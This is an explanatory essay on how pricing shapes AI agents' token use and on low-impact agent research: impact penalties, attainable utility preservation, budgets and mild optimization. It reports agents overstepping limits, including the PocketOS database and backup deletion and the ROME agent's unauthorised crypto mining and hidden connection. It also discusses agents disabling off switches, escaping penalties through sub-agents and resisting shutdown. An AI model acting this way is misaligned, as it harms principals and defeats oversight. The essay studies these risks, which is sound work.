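The companies that train models also sell their output, and their pricing affects how much they gain when an agent uses fewer tokens. Suppose a job uses $6 of tokens at list price: $2 for the essential work, $2 for a useful check and $2 for waste. The seller spends 60 cents on computing for every dollar of tokens. Under a subscription, the customer pays a flat fee that averages $5 per job.

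| What the agent does | Seller's profit, metered billing | Seller's profit, flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Work, check and waste | $2.40 | $1.40 |
| Work and check | $1.60 | $2.60 |
| Work only | $0.80 | $3.80 |

The customer wants the middle row. The seller earns most from the top row under metered billing and from the bottom row under a flat fee. Since many sellers offer the same model under both kinds of contract, the financial incentives that shape its training depend partly on which kind brings in more business.

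Customers can change this calculation by switching sellers. A metered seller that removes the waste cuts the price of a job from $6 to $4, and makes the same profit as before if it attracts 50% more jobs. For this to work, customers have to compare the cost of finished jobs, but price lists show the cost of tokens. A model at $4 per million tokens looks cheaper than one at $6, but if it needs 2 million tokens for a repair and the other needs 1 million, the repair costs $8 instead of $6.

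A shortage of computing power also gives sellers a reason to train agents to be thrifty. If a seller's machines can produce $600,000 of tokens a day and customers want more than that, the seller will sell every token whether or not agents waste some. Without the waste, the same machines complete 150,000 jobs a day instead of 100,000, and the seller can charge more per token because each one accomplishes more. The seller loses nothing by training for thrift as long as demand exceeds capacity.

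Some evidence suggests that one seller has moved in this direction. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) uses data from a site that pits agents against each other on real work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did about as much reasoning as their opponents, but the 6.2 versions of both did much less and produced fewer tokens per task. micjm infers that OpenAI tuned them to save money, but token counts alone can't rule out that the models became better at the work and needed fewer tokens. micjm also describes the release as widely panned, which we would expect if OpenAI had cut useful checking, but complaints about a new model can have many causes.

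### Honest meters and wasteful agents

Metered billing also tempts the seller to overstate usage. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. The word "postage" might be one token, or as many as seven if each letter is a token. The customer sees the word but can't verify how the model produced it, so a dishonest provider could report more tokens than the model generated and charge for the extra ones.

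Requiring providers to reveal more about how the model generated its text makes cheating harder, because an odd division of the text into tokens looks suspicious. But the researchers built a procedure that finds plausible divisions with more tokens, and it costs less to run than it earns. They prove that providers have no financial incentive to cheat only if the price is proportional to the number of characters. "Postage" has seven letters however the provider divides it. A provider can set the price per character so that its average profit margin stays the same.

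Another remedy is an outside audit. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), by the same group, describes a statistical test for an auditor who sends a provider a series of requests. In experiments, the test caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, while keeping the chance of wrongly accusing an honest one below 5%. Token counts are harder to check when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because there is no visible text to count. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to a mathematical fingerprint of each hidden token, and an auditor can sample these fingerprints. The method detected inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases.

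These studies show that providers could overcharge, not that any of them has done so. They also address overcharging rather than waste. When an agent opens the same file six times, the model processes those tokens each time, and an accurate bill will include them all. Pricing by the character doesn't help either, since a seller would still earn more from a longer answer.

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for OpenAI or any other provider as a goal in itself. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should reply that the free plan may well be enough. By the same rule, an agent shouldn't start extra sub-agents because they earn the provider more money. Askell and colleagues call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, but they don't want it to value that success for its own sake.

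A rule against pursuing revenue doesn't determine what the company trains the model to do. An agent that rereads files out of habit follows the rule but still increases the customer's bill. Removing the habit takes effort, and the company has to decide whether that effort is worthwhile.

Customers could give the seller a reason to cut waste by buying results instead of tokens. Suppose the bookshop pays $10 for a repair, but only if the postage rates are still correct after 30 days. The seller now bears the cost of any waste. But the fee is too small to make the useful check worth running. The check costs the seller $1.20 and lowers the chance of a mistake by two percentage points, which saves the seller only 20 cents in lost fees. The seller would have to lose at least $1.20/0.02 = $60 for each mistake to justify the check. That is much less than the $1,500 the mistake would cost the shop,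 so the two have room to agree on a refund plus compensation.

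## How low-impact agents are meant to work

OpenAI's Model Spec counts the money an agent spends as one kind of side effect. Years before language-model agents could rent a server, researchers looking for ways to limit side effects in general proposed low-impact agents, which lose reward for changing the world more than their task requires.

### What a task description leaves out

Suppose the bookshop rewards an agent only for making its website load faster. The agent could delete ten years of customer reviews, because shorter pages load faster. The owner never told it to keep the reviews, the order history or the backups, and she could not have listed everything she would mind losing.

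*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because people may want to do other things in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room has ruled out every later task that involves the vase. A designer can add a penalty for each kind of damage they discover, but these penalties don't cover damage that nobody foresaw.

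An impact penalty should work without such a list:

reward = task reward − w × impact

Impact is the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The weight w sets how much that distance matters, as it does for spending in a cost penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of what the penalty should achieve. Making an omelette earns enough reward to justify breaking eggs, but walking through a vase saves only a few steps, so the agent should go around it.

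### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) is about much more powerful systems. A superintelligent AI that has to filter spam could do it by shutting down the internet. Their baseline for measuring impact is the world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on.

Every action moves atoms around, so the AI needs a rougher description of the world to compare. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Io, one of Jupiter's moons. If v is one possible combination of these facts, the impact is

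R = maxᵥ |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|

The AI estimates both probabilities itself. It would struggle to take over the world without shifting some of them.

Because the formula compares probabilities, it doesn't count accidents that nobody could predict. If the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and his vote then decides an election, the world changes a great deal. But the AI couldn't have known which way he would vote, so the probabilities hardly change.

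Taking the largest difference can also miss a real change. Suppose a million combinations would be equally likely without the AI, and a completely different million would be equally likely with it. The largest difference in any combination's probability would be only one in a million, even though the AI had changed every possible outcome. Adding up the differences would detect this change, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow other ways of comparing the two worlds.

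Some low-impact designs also try to allow a useful effect. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each assumes that the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss and counts its own answer as harmless. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it. This method fails if either AI can see that the other is running. Several AIs could also have a large combined effect by accident, even if each stays within its own limit.

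### Keeping other states within reach

The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues replaces the billions of facts with a question about options: how many states of the world could the agent still bring about? They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Their penalty, called relative reachability, is

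impact = (1/n) Σₛ max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

where the sum covers all n states s. Only losses count.

Suppose a room has 100 possible states, all reachable at the start, and the number of steps needed to reach them doesn't matter. If the agent pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only 40 states, the impact is 0.6. If it pushes the box along the wall and can still reach 90, the impact is 0.1. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives both pushes the maximum impact of 1 if neither is fully reversible. It therefore treats small irreversible changes the same as large ones.

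### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of side goals that it never has to pursue. The agent estimates how well it could pursue each one after an action a, and how well it could if it did nothing:

impact = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

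Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on side goal i. Both gains and losses count. The example below has two side goals and a weight of 0.25.

| | Do nothing | Strong action | Mild action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Best score on side goal 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Best score on side goal 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Total change | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Reward after penalty | 0 | 2 | 2.25 |

The strong action lowers one score by 3 and raises the other by 1, for a total change of 4. The penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which leaves 2. The mild action's penalty is only 0.25, so the agent chooses it. If the penalty counted only losses, the two actions would tie at 2.25.

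The published formula also divides the change by the total score for doing nothing, here 18, so that the units of the side goals don't matter. A weight of 4.5 would then give the same results.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's capability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch counts as a gain, since an agent that stays on can pursue almost any goal better than one that is about to shut down. In the bookshop, the penalty on gains would discourage an agent from giving itself administrator rights that the job doesn't need.

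The side goals don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reasoned that a broken machine or a spilled can of paint interferes with so many goals that it will also affect some of the random ones.

### Tests in grid worlds and SafeLife

The main experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and their agents were small programs that learned to play simple games from scratch.

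Turner and colleagues used five grid worlds with dozens of states each. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in four of them and for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt in the fifth. The researchers subtracted 2 points from its score for a side effect, but left this deduction out of the agent's reward.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP | AUP, losses only |
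|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

AUP did better than relative reachability partly because of other design choices, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same choices. The AUP agent also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test.

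Krakovna and colleagues ran similar tests in 2018. For each penalty in each world, they chose the weight that did best on the hidden score, which measures how well the agent did what the designer really wanted. A designer who had that score could train the agent on it directly, so these results show what a penalty can do with an ideal weight.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns points for creating gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns are in the agent's way, and disturbing them doesn't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells' final positions with where they would have been without the agent.

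In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave the agent one side goal, which was to make a single number large. A small network learned to produce that number by compressing the agent's view. The agent then trained on its real task while the penalty's weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same method without the penalty.

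| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% of the unpenalized agent's | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A side goal with no apparent meaning still protected patterns that the reward ignored, usually with little or no loss in task performance. Turner and colleagues had tuned their settings on only the first of these tasks, which makes the other results more convincing. But they tested the agents in the same worlds used for training, and side effects tended to rise when the agents trained on a wider range of worlds. Performance also got worse with more than two side goals, and they could not explain why.

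An agent with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state did less damage than the AUP agent in two tasks but always earned less reward. In the task with random cells, it usually earned none.

### What to compare the world with

That failure is an example of a general problem with baselines. An agent whose baseline is the starting state has reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Agents that used relative reachability or AUP with this baseline took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi can't be undone. At the bookshop, every sale changes the stock, so an agent with this baseline would have reason to block orders.

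If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has no reason to stop the customer eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. The vase would have smashed without the agent, so it counts as impact for as long as it stays unbroken. Some agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break. The bookshop's agent could likewise correct the postage rates and then change them back.

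AUP normally compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. To catch delayed damage, the agent also simulates what would follow if it did nothing further. Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that this method can still fail. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward, so it has no reason to close it.

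They therefore recommend returning to a comparison with the world in which the agent never acted, where closing the door does reduce the penalty. The designer would reward the agent for as long as the task stays done, to stop it from undoing its real work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no finished state to reward. A reward large enough to protect the result may also outweigh the harm the result does, and an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to resist being shut down. They suggest identifying which events the finished task causes, and forbidding the agent only from undoing those. This requires a causal model of the environment, and they leave open how to handle tasks without a clear goal.

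*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, suggests a possible compromise. The agent would plan over a short period and compare its plan with doing nothing for that period. It would then close the door behind it when it leaves a room, for example, but would have no reason to reverse something it did last year that other people may now rely on.

A baseline in which the agent does nothing works only if doing nothing is safe. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent then isn't penalized for spilling the coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too. A designer can choose a better default, such as staying in the lane, but has to work it out for each kind of task.

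### Which changes count

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The AI could choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty wouldn't fix this, because the penalty measures the waste's mass rather than its harm. The penalty would also discourage the AI from absorbing carbon dioxide at no cost, which everyone would welcome.

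The designer can choose side goals that reflect what people value, but then has to start listing those values, which the impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Naiff and Goel reply that judging impact is easier than judging value. People who disagree about whether to invade a country still agree that an invasion is a big change. A model could learn from human ratings what counts as impact, and treat an action as impactful if any rater does. This would make the agent overcautious but not dangerous, provided it doesn't learn to exploit mistakes in the ratings.

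They also describe a loophole in AUP, which penalizes an agent for increasing its own ability to pursue goals. The agent can avoid the penalty by creating a second agent that gains the power instead. This was a theoretical worry in grid worlds, but many current agents routinely start other agents. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure doesn't have this loophole, because it compares states of the world regardless of who caused them. But every measure depends on the agent's own predictions, so an agent whose predictions are wrong can do great damage while calculating that its impact is low.

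### Finding a weight that works

In the example with two side goals, the agent takes the strong action at any weight below 1/6, the mild action between 1/6 and 2.5, and no action above 2.5. This gives a designer plenty of room to find a good weight, but only because a mild action exists. Without it, the agent takes the strong action up to a weight of 0.75 and does nothing above that, so no weight provides protection while still letting the agent work.

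A designer can start with a very high weight on the impact penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer could lower it a million times with no effect, and that the next reduction could skip the safe range and produce dangerous behavior. For some tasks there may be no safe range. In SafeLife, the agent was more cautious at a weight of 0.5 than at 0.1, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

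Chaotic environments make it harder to choose the penalty's weight. If every movement alters next month's weather, an agent that predicts well will judge all its actions to be high-impact. Lindner and colleagues point out that a weight low enough to let the agent act may also be too low to prevent real damage. Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, should help, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had built such a penalty.

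### Attempts with language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's weight automatically while the agent works. They keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the side goals with scores from other models, called overseers. For each possible action, the program adds up how far each overseer's score for that action is from its score for a cautious default action. After each step, the program updates the weight as a self-adjusting cost penalty does, but compares harm rather than cost with the designer's target.

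The test used text-based adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Target rate of avoidable violations | Actual rate | Game reward |
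|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent avoided about four in ten violations without losing reward, but avoiding more reduced its reward substantially. The method also kept violations close to the target in a software repair test.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate can't stay above the target, but the guarantee is weak over short runs. If a weight of 0.8 were enough to make the agent always choose the default, their adjustment speed could still leave the rate 9 percentage points over the target after 100 steps. They acknowledge that controlling an average is a poor defense against rare catastrophes, and that outside a game people often can't tell right away whether an action did harm.

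The game also made the job easier than usual. The default was the action with the fewest violations, so the program already had information about violations that an impact penalty is supposed to work without. And the overseers looked for five named kinds of wrongdoing, whereas AUP was designed to work without such a list.

Other recent methods check whether an agent can undo its actions. *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call between 0 and 1. A call that another call can reverse keeps its full base weight, and one that the agent can only partly make up for loses a share of that weight. For example, a call with a base weight of 1 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.8. Calls that use something up for good or have effects outside the system score 0. POLAR blocks any call that scores below a threshold. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a forerunner. In its method, people declare in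 advance how reversible each tool call is, and ordinary software then classifies the calls without consulting a model.

Researchers have also measured how often current agents cause side effects when nobody is trying to make them misbehave. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized. The agents made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs overall. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

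Ambiguous requests caused much of the trouble. If Alice had sent two emails about a plan with the same subject, an agent told to forward her email would often pick one instead of asking which. Even when the request was clear, agents did something extra, such as commenting on a related ticket, in 4.1% of successful runs. Telling three of the models to confirm before acting cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

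This test needs a list of permitted changes for every task. Researchers can write lists for 201 tasks, but a shopkeeper won't write one for each request to an agent. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) avoids some of this work by automatically generating its tests for harm from existing tasks for coding agents.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, don't use an impact measure. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a competent person might try, and ranks them by how well they are likely to do the task. It then picks one at random from the top of the ranking, say the best 10%, instead of taking the best one.

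Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 would be disastrous. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan will choose a disastrous one whenever it scores highest. A quantilizer that picks from the best 10% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing one in each decision, even if all the disastrous plans are near the top. But over 1,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. As Krakovna and colleagues note, a quantilizer also has no way to measure side effects, so within the top 10% it is as likely to pick a plan that deletes the customer reviews as an equally ordinary one that keeps them.

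## Whether limiting costs also limits impact

A cost penalty and an impact penalty both subtract from the reward, and an agent can minimize either by doing nothing. If low-cost runs were also harmless, developers could limit costs and stop looking for a measure of impact.

### Comparing the two penalties

Naiff and Goel divide the problem of measuring impact into three parts: choosing a baseline, measuring the distance from it, and predicting what an action will do. The first two are easy for cost, because the baseline is spending nothing and the distance is measured in dollars. Predicting costs is hard, but an agent can eventually check its forecast against the invoice. Impact has no equivalent record, so an agent that wrongly predicts a low impact may never find out.

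Measuring impact in physical units doesn't solve the problem. Naiff and Goel repeat Stuart Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions put the Earth very slightly off balance, which moves the planets noticeably over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would add almost nothing to the total.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, an online essay that sets out a version of AUP, the penalty based on side goals, instead constructs a unit of impact from a job that uses very few resources. The agent has a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The unit is the agent's estimate of how much using the device would change its ability to pursue other goals, and the agent's impact budget is a multiple of that unit.

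The two penalties also give an agent different reasons to do nothing. In the grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal ended the game, after which the agent could no longer pursue any side goal. The impact penalty treated this as a huge change, so finishing earned 1 − w, where w is the penalty's weight, and an agent with a weight above 1 never finished. With a correctly weighted cost penalty, an agent gives up only when the job isn't worth its cost.

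### Four cases

Cost and impact can each be high or low, and all four combinations occur.

| Case | Cost to the principal | Effect on anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a company's main database | Under a cent | Very large |
| Analyzing ten years of sales on an isolated copy of the data | $400 | Almost none |
| Preparing to scan DN42 | $6,531.30 before the refund | Moderate |
| Answering a short question | Under a cent | Almost none |

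The second and fourth are hypothetical. The first happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* reports that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credentials problem during a routine job in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting the company's live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, also wiped the backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the outage lasted 30 hours. According to PC Gamer, the story ended well thanks to Railway.

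If the command took 200 tokens, it would cost 0.4 cents at $20 per million. A $10 cap on all spending would have stopped the DN42 agent and allowed the short answer, but it would also have allowed the deletion and stopped the harmless sales analysis.

Even in the DN42 case, the agent's bill was largely separate from its effect on others. Lan Tian reports that members were uneasy about an index that would involve probing their machines, and that the agent built a website describing how people behaved in the members' chat channel. Using cheaper servers would have avoided nearly all of the cost without resolving either complaint. It would have limited the traffic, though, because a $5 server couldn't have sent anywhere near the 20 gigabits per second the agent had planned.

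### What a budget puts out of reach

Some harm requires money. If h is the most harm an agent can do with a dollar and B is its budget, then

harm ≤ h × B

Cutting the budget from $1,000 to $10 lowers this ceiling by a factor of 100, without anyone having to list the possible side effects first. The harness or the payment service enforces the budget, so the ceiling holds even when the agent's predictions are wrong. An impact penalty has neither advantage if it relies on the agent's own estimates.

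The ceiling is useful only if h is small. At 10 cents an hour, $10 rents one server for 100 hours, which limits the damage reasonably well. If sending an email costs a hundredth of a cent, the same $10 pays for 100,000 emails. In the PocketOS deletion, h was so large that no workable budget would have helped.

A budget also limits delegation, the loophole in AUP, because a second agent needs computing power too. If both agents run on the principal's account, a shared cap covers them both. In the reported Codex case, a shared cap of $1,000 would have allowed about ten of the 826 child tasks. An agent could still avoid the cap by delegating to a second agent that runs on someone else's computer.

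### Bounded tasks and mild optimization

Writers on AI safety have long discussed limiting the resources an AI uses, usually with systems far more powerful than today's agents in mind. The Arbital encyclopedia article *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with limited effort. Such an AI needs only as much power as its tasks require and can consult its user along the way, whereas an AI that pursued long-term goals on its own would presumably improve itself as much as it could.

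Giving the AI a modest goal isn't enough to limit its effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with a version of Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in which a broomstick gets full marks if a cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. The broomstick can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because its cameras might be faulty. Another bucket always makes success slightly more probable, so it keeps pouring until it floods the workshop.

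A cost penalty gives the broomstick a reason to stop. If a full cauldron is worth $100 and each bucket costs one cent, the broomstick should stop when another bucket would raise the chance of success by less than 0.01 percentage points. Arbital instead proposes accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, but notes that such a plan could still flood the workshop, or destroy the world after 1 p.m. It treats excess effort and excess impact as separate problems. Arbital's *Limited AGI* similarly distinguishes an AI that tries to do only a bounded amount from one that has no wish to carry out large-scale plans.

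Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that an AI shouldn't try too hard to perfect its score. If asked to paint one car pink, an AI with only a low-impact rule may go to extremes to eliminate every side effect, while one that only optimizes mildly may settle for an easy plan that happens to paint everything pink. The article therefore recommends combining bounded tasks, low impact and mild optimization. It also warns that a capable AI that puts in little effort itself might still build a second AI that optimizes much harder.

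The best case for a cost penalty as a safety measure is that it could produce mild optimization by itself. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets, each printed with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can cash in only the highest one. If the best ticket so far is x, another raises it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. When each ticket costs c, the player should therefore stop once

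x ≥ 1 − √(2c)

If each ticket costs 0.005, the player should keep buying tickets until one is worth at least 0.9. At 0.02 each, a ticket worth at least 0.8 is enough, and finding one takes five tickets on average. If tickets were free, the player would never have a reason to stop. An agent whose thinking uses resources faces the same choice when it searches for a plan, and should accept one that is good enough.

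Considering fewer plans could make the agent safer. Suppose, as in the quantilizer example, that one plan in 10,000 is disastrous and gets the highest score. An agent that considers five plans at random has a 0.05% chance of finding a disastrous one, while an agent that considers 10,000 has a 63% chance.

The essay suggests that mildness might protect a badly designed penalty. An agent could escape the penalty by moving its computation somewhere the developer doesn't count it, but a mild agent might settle for an ordinary plan before it discovers this option. The protection weakens over time, because the agent gets another chance to escape at every step and a single full escape removes the penalty. With a 1% chance per step, the agent has a 95% chance of escaping within 300 steps. According to the essay, a straightforward version probably won't work reliably.

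Charging for computation also favors plans that are simple and quick to carry out. At PocketOS, deleting the database was both.

A forum post, *The advantage of not being open ended*, proposes giving an AI a fixed budget for each task and requiring approval of its plan. In its example, an AI has to improve a chess program and may first improve itself. It gets 10,000 processor cycles to propose how to divide another 10 million between the two jobs, then waits for approval. Because the total is fixed, the decision is simple enough for a less capable program to check.

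A commenter objects that an AI with an open-ended goal would still look for ways around the budget, such as running a successor on another computer or exploiting a bug. The commenter would rather give the AI a goal that needs few resources. The post already addresses part of this objection by also recommending a clear finishing condition and monitoring of outsourced work. An agent told to "correct the postage rates" gains little from more money once the rates are correct. But "increase sales as much as possible" has no finishing condition, so an agent with a $10 budget would still have a reason to seek more money.

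Eric Drexler thinks bounded work is the normal case. In his talk *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), he describes AI systems that perform services "in bounded time with bounded resources". His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute argues that even highly intelligent systems can perform bounded tasks without acquiring dangerous general-purpose goals such as gathering resources. On this view, a budget is part of the task's description and doesn't have to restrain an AI that seeks more resources. But Drexler accepts that people could combine services into agents that pursue broad goals, and that such agents could emerge unintentionally.

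A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* disputes Drexler's further claim that optimization means minimizing resource use. The commenter's counterexample is a salesman, who wants to sell as much as possible. Both can be right, since an agent that sells books can learn to spend less on each sale and use the savings to sell more.

### Passing costs to other people

An agent that only minimizes its principal's bill has a reason to make others pay. Suppose the bookshop's agent needs 10,000 delivery prices. It can buy them from a data service for $5, or request them one by one from the courier's website, which costs the shop nothing but costs the courier $20 in extra capacity. The second method saves the shop $5 but costs the shop and the courier $15 more in total. A cost penalty based on the shop's bill would teach the agent to choose the second method.

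The same penalty favors irreversible shortcuts. Deleting old order records is cheaper than sorting them, and skipping a backup saves on storage. The penalty also favors using somebody else's computing power, because that costs the principal less than paying for its own.

Agents have shifted work onto others and used computing power without permission, though apparently not to save their principals money. The DN42 agent, for example, tried to get volunteers to do its registration work because, according to Lan Tian, its instructions didn't allow it to write code in the registry.

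In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that a research team affiliated with Alibaba caught an agent called ROME trying to mine cryptocurrency during its training. The agent also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and its behavior set off security alarms. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reported that no prompt asked for this and the assigned task didn't require it.

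ROME diverted processors that the team had set aside for training. This raised operating costs, according to the team's account quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. The case shows that an agent may use computing power without authorization, but not that pressure to limit costs makes this more likely. A penalty on all processor time would have discouraged the mining, while a penalty on tokens alone would barely have counted it. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME, describes software that restricts network access for each training environment, which is a more direct safeguard against hidden connections.

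To test whether a cost penalty encourages this behavior, researchers could give agents a choice between a paid server and an unguarded one that belongs to someone else. If agents trained with the penalty used the unguarded server more often than agents trained without it, the worry would be justified.

Developers could also add costs to outsiders to the penalty. If the agent lost 0.2 cents of reward for each request to the courier's website, 10,000 requests would cost it $20, so it would buy the data for $5 instead. But someone has to identify and price each of these costs.

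### What AUP implies about money

*Towards a New Impact Measure* counts both committing resources to one goal and gaining resources as impact. The essay doesn't apply this to a bank account, but if we do, AUP would count both spending and gaining money as impact, while a cost limit would restrict only spending.

Suppose an agent controls $1,000 and has one side goal, where it can score one point for every $100 it has. If it does nothing, its best possible score is 10. Spending $200 lowers this to 8, and earning $200 raises it to 12.

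| What the agent does | Total spending | Spending minus earnings | Change that AUP penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $200 | $200 | $200 | 2 |
| Earns $200 | $0 | −$200 | 2 |
| Spends $200, then earns $200 | $200 | $0 | 4 |

In the last row, AUP adds the two changes because it assesses each action separately.

A developer who subtracts earnings from costs rewards the agent for making money. The agent could then improve its score by mining cryptocurrency to pay for its own tokens. A penalty on total spending removes this reward but doesn't discourage the agent from gathering money. AUP does discourage it, which helps if the developer is worried about the agent accumulating power but interferes with jobs that require earning money, such as selling books.

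AUP also measures what the agent can do, which may have little to do with what its principal loses. Suppose the agent orders $200 of stock and the principal pays later from an account the agent can't use. The principal is $200 poorer, but the agent's ability to pursue its side goals has hardly changed. The essay uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, which works poorly for money when the agent and its principal have separate accounts.

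An impact penalty might still reduce computing costs somewhat. The essay speculates that trying as hard as possible to minimize impact would itself count as impact, because thinking uses energy.

### Where a cost limit is enough

A cost limit can replace an impact penalty where harm grows with spending, as it does when an agent rents servers, orders stock or starts other agents. Developers can apply a cost limit today, but before applying an impact penalty they would have to choose a baseline and a way to measure impact.

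When an action can do harm while using few resources, the principal needs controls other than cost limits. PocketOS needed a credential that couldn't delete the live database, and backups that the same call couldn't delete. Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent itself avoid actions with a high impact and a low or very uncertain value. Deleting a database to get past a credential problem is a clear example.

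Some of these controls increase costs. Asking the owner to confirm a deletion uses a few dollars' worth of her time, far less than losing a database would cost her, but an agent under strong pressure to save money might skip the question.

An impact limit cannot replace a cost limit either. An agent that repeats the same calculation for a month on an isolated machine may disturb nobody, but its principal still has to pay for the computing time.
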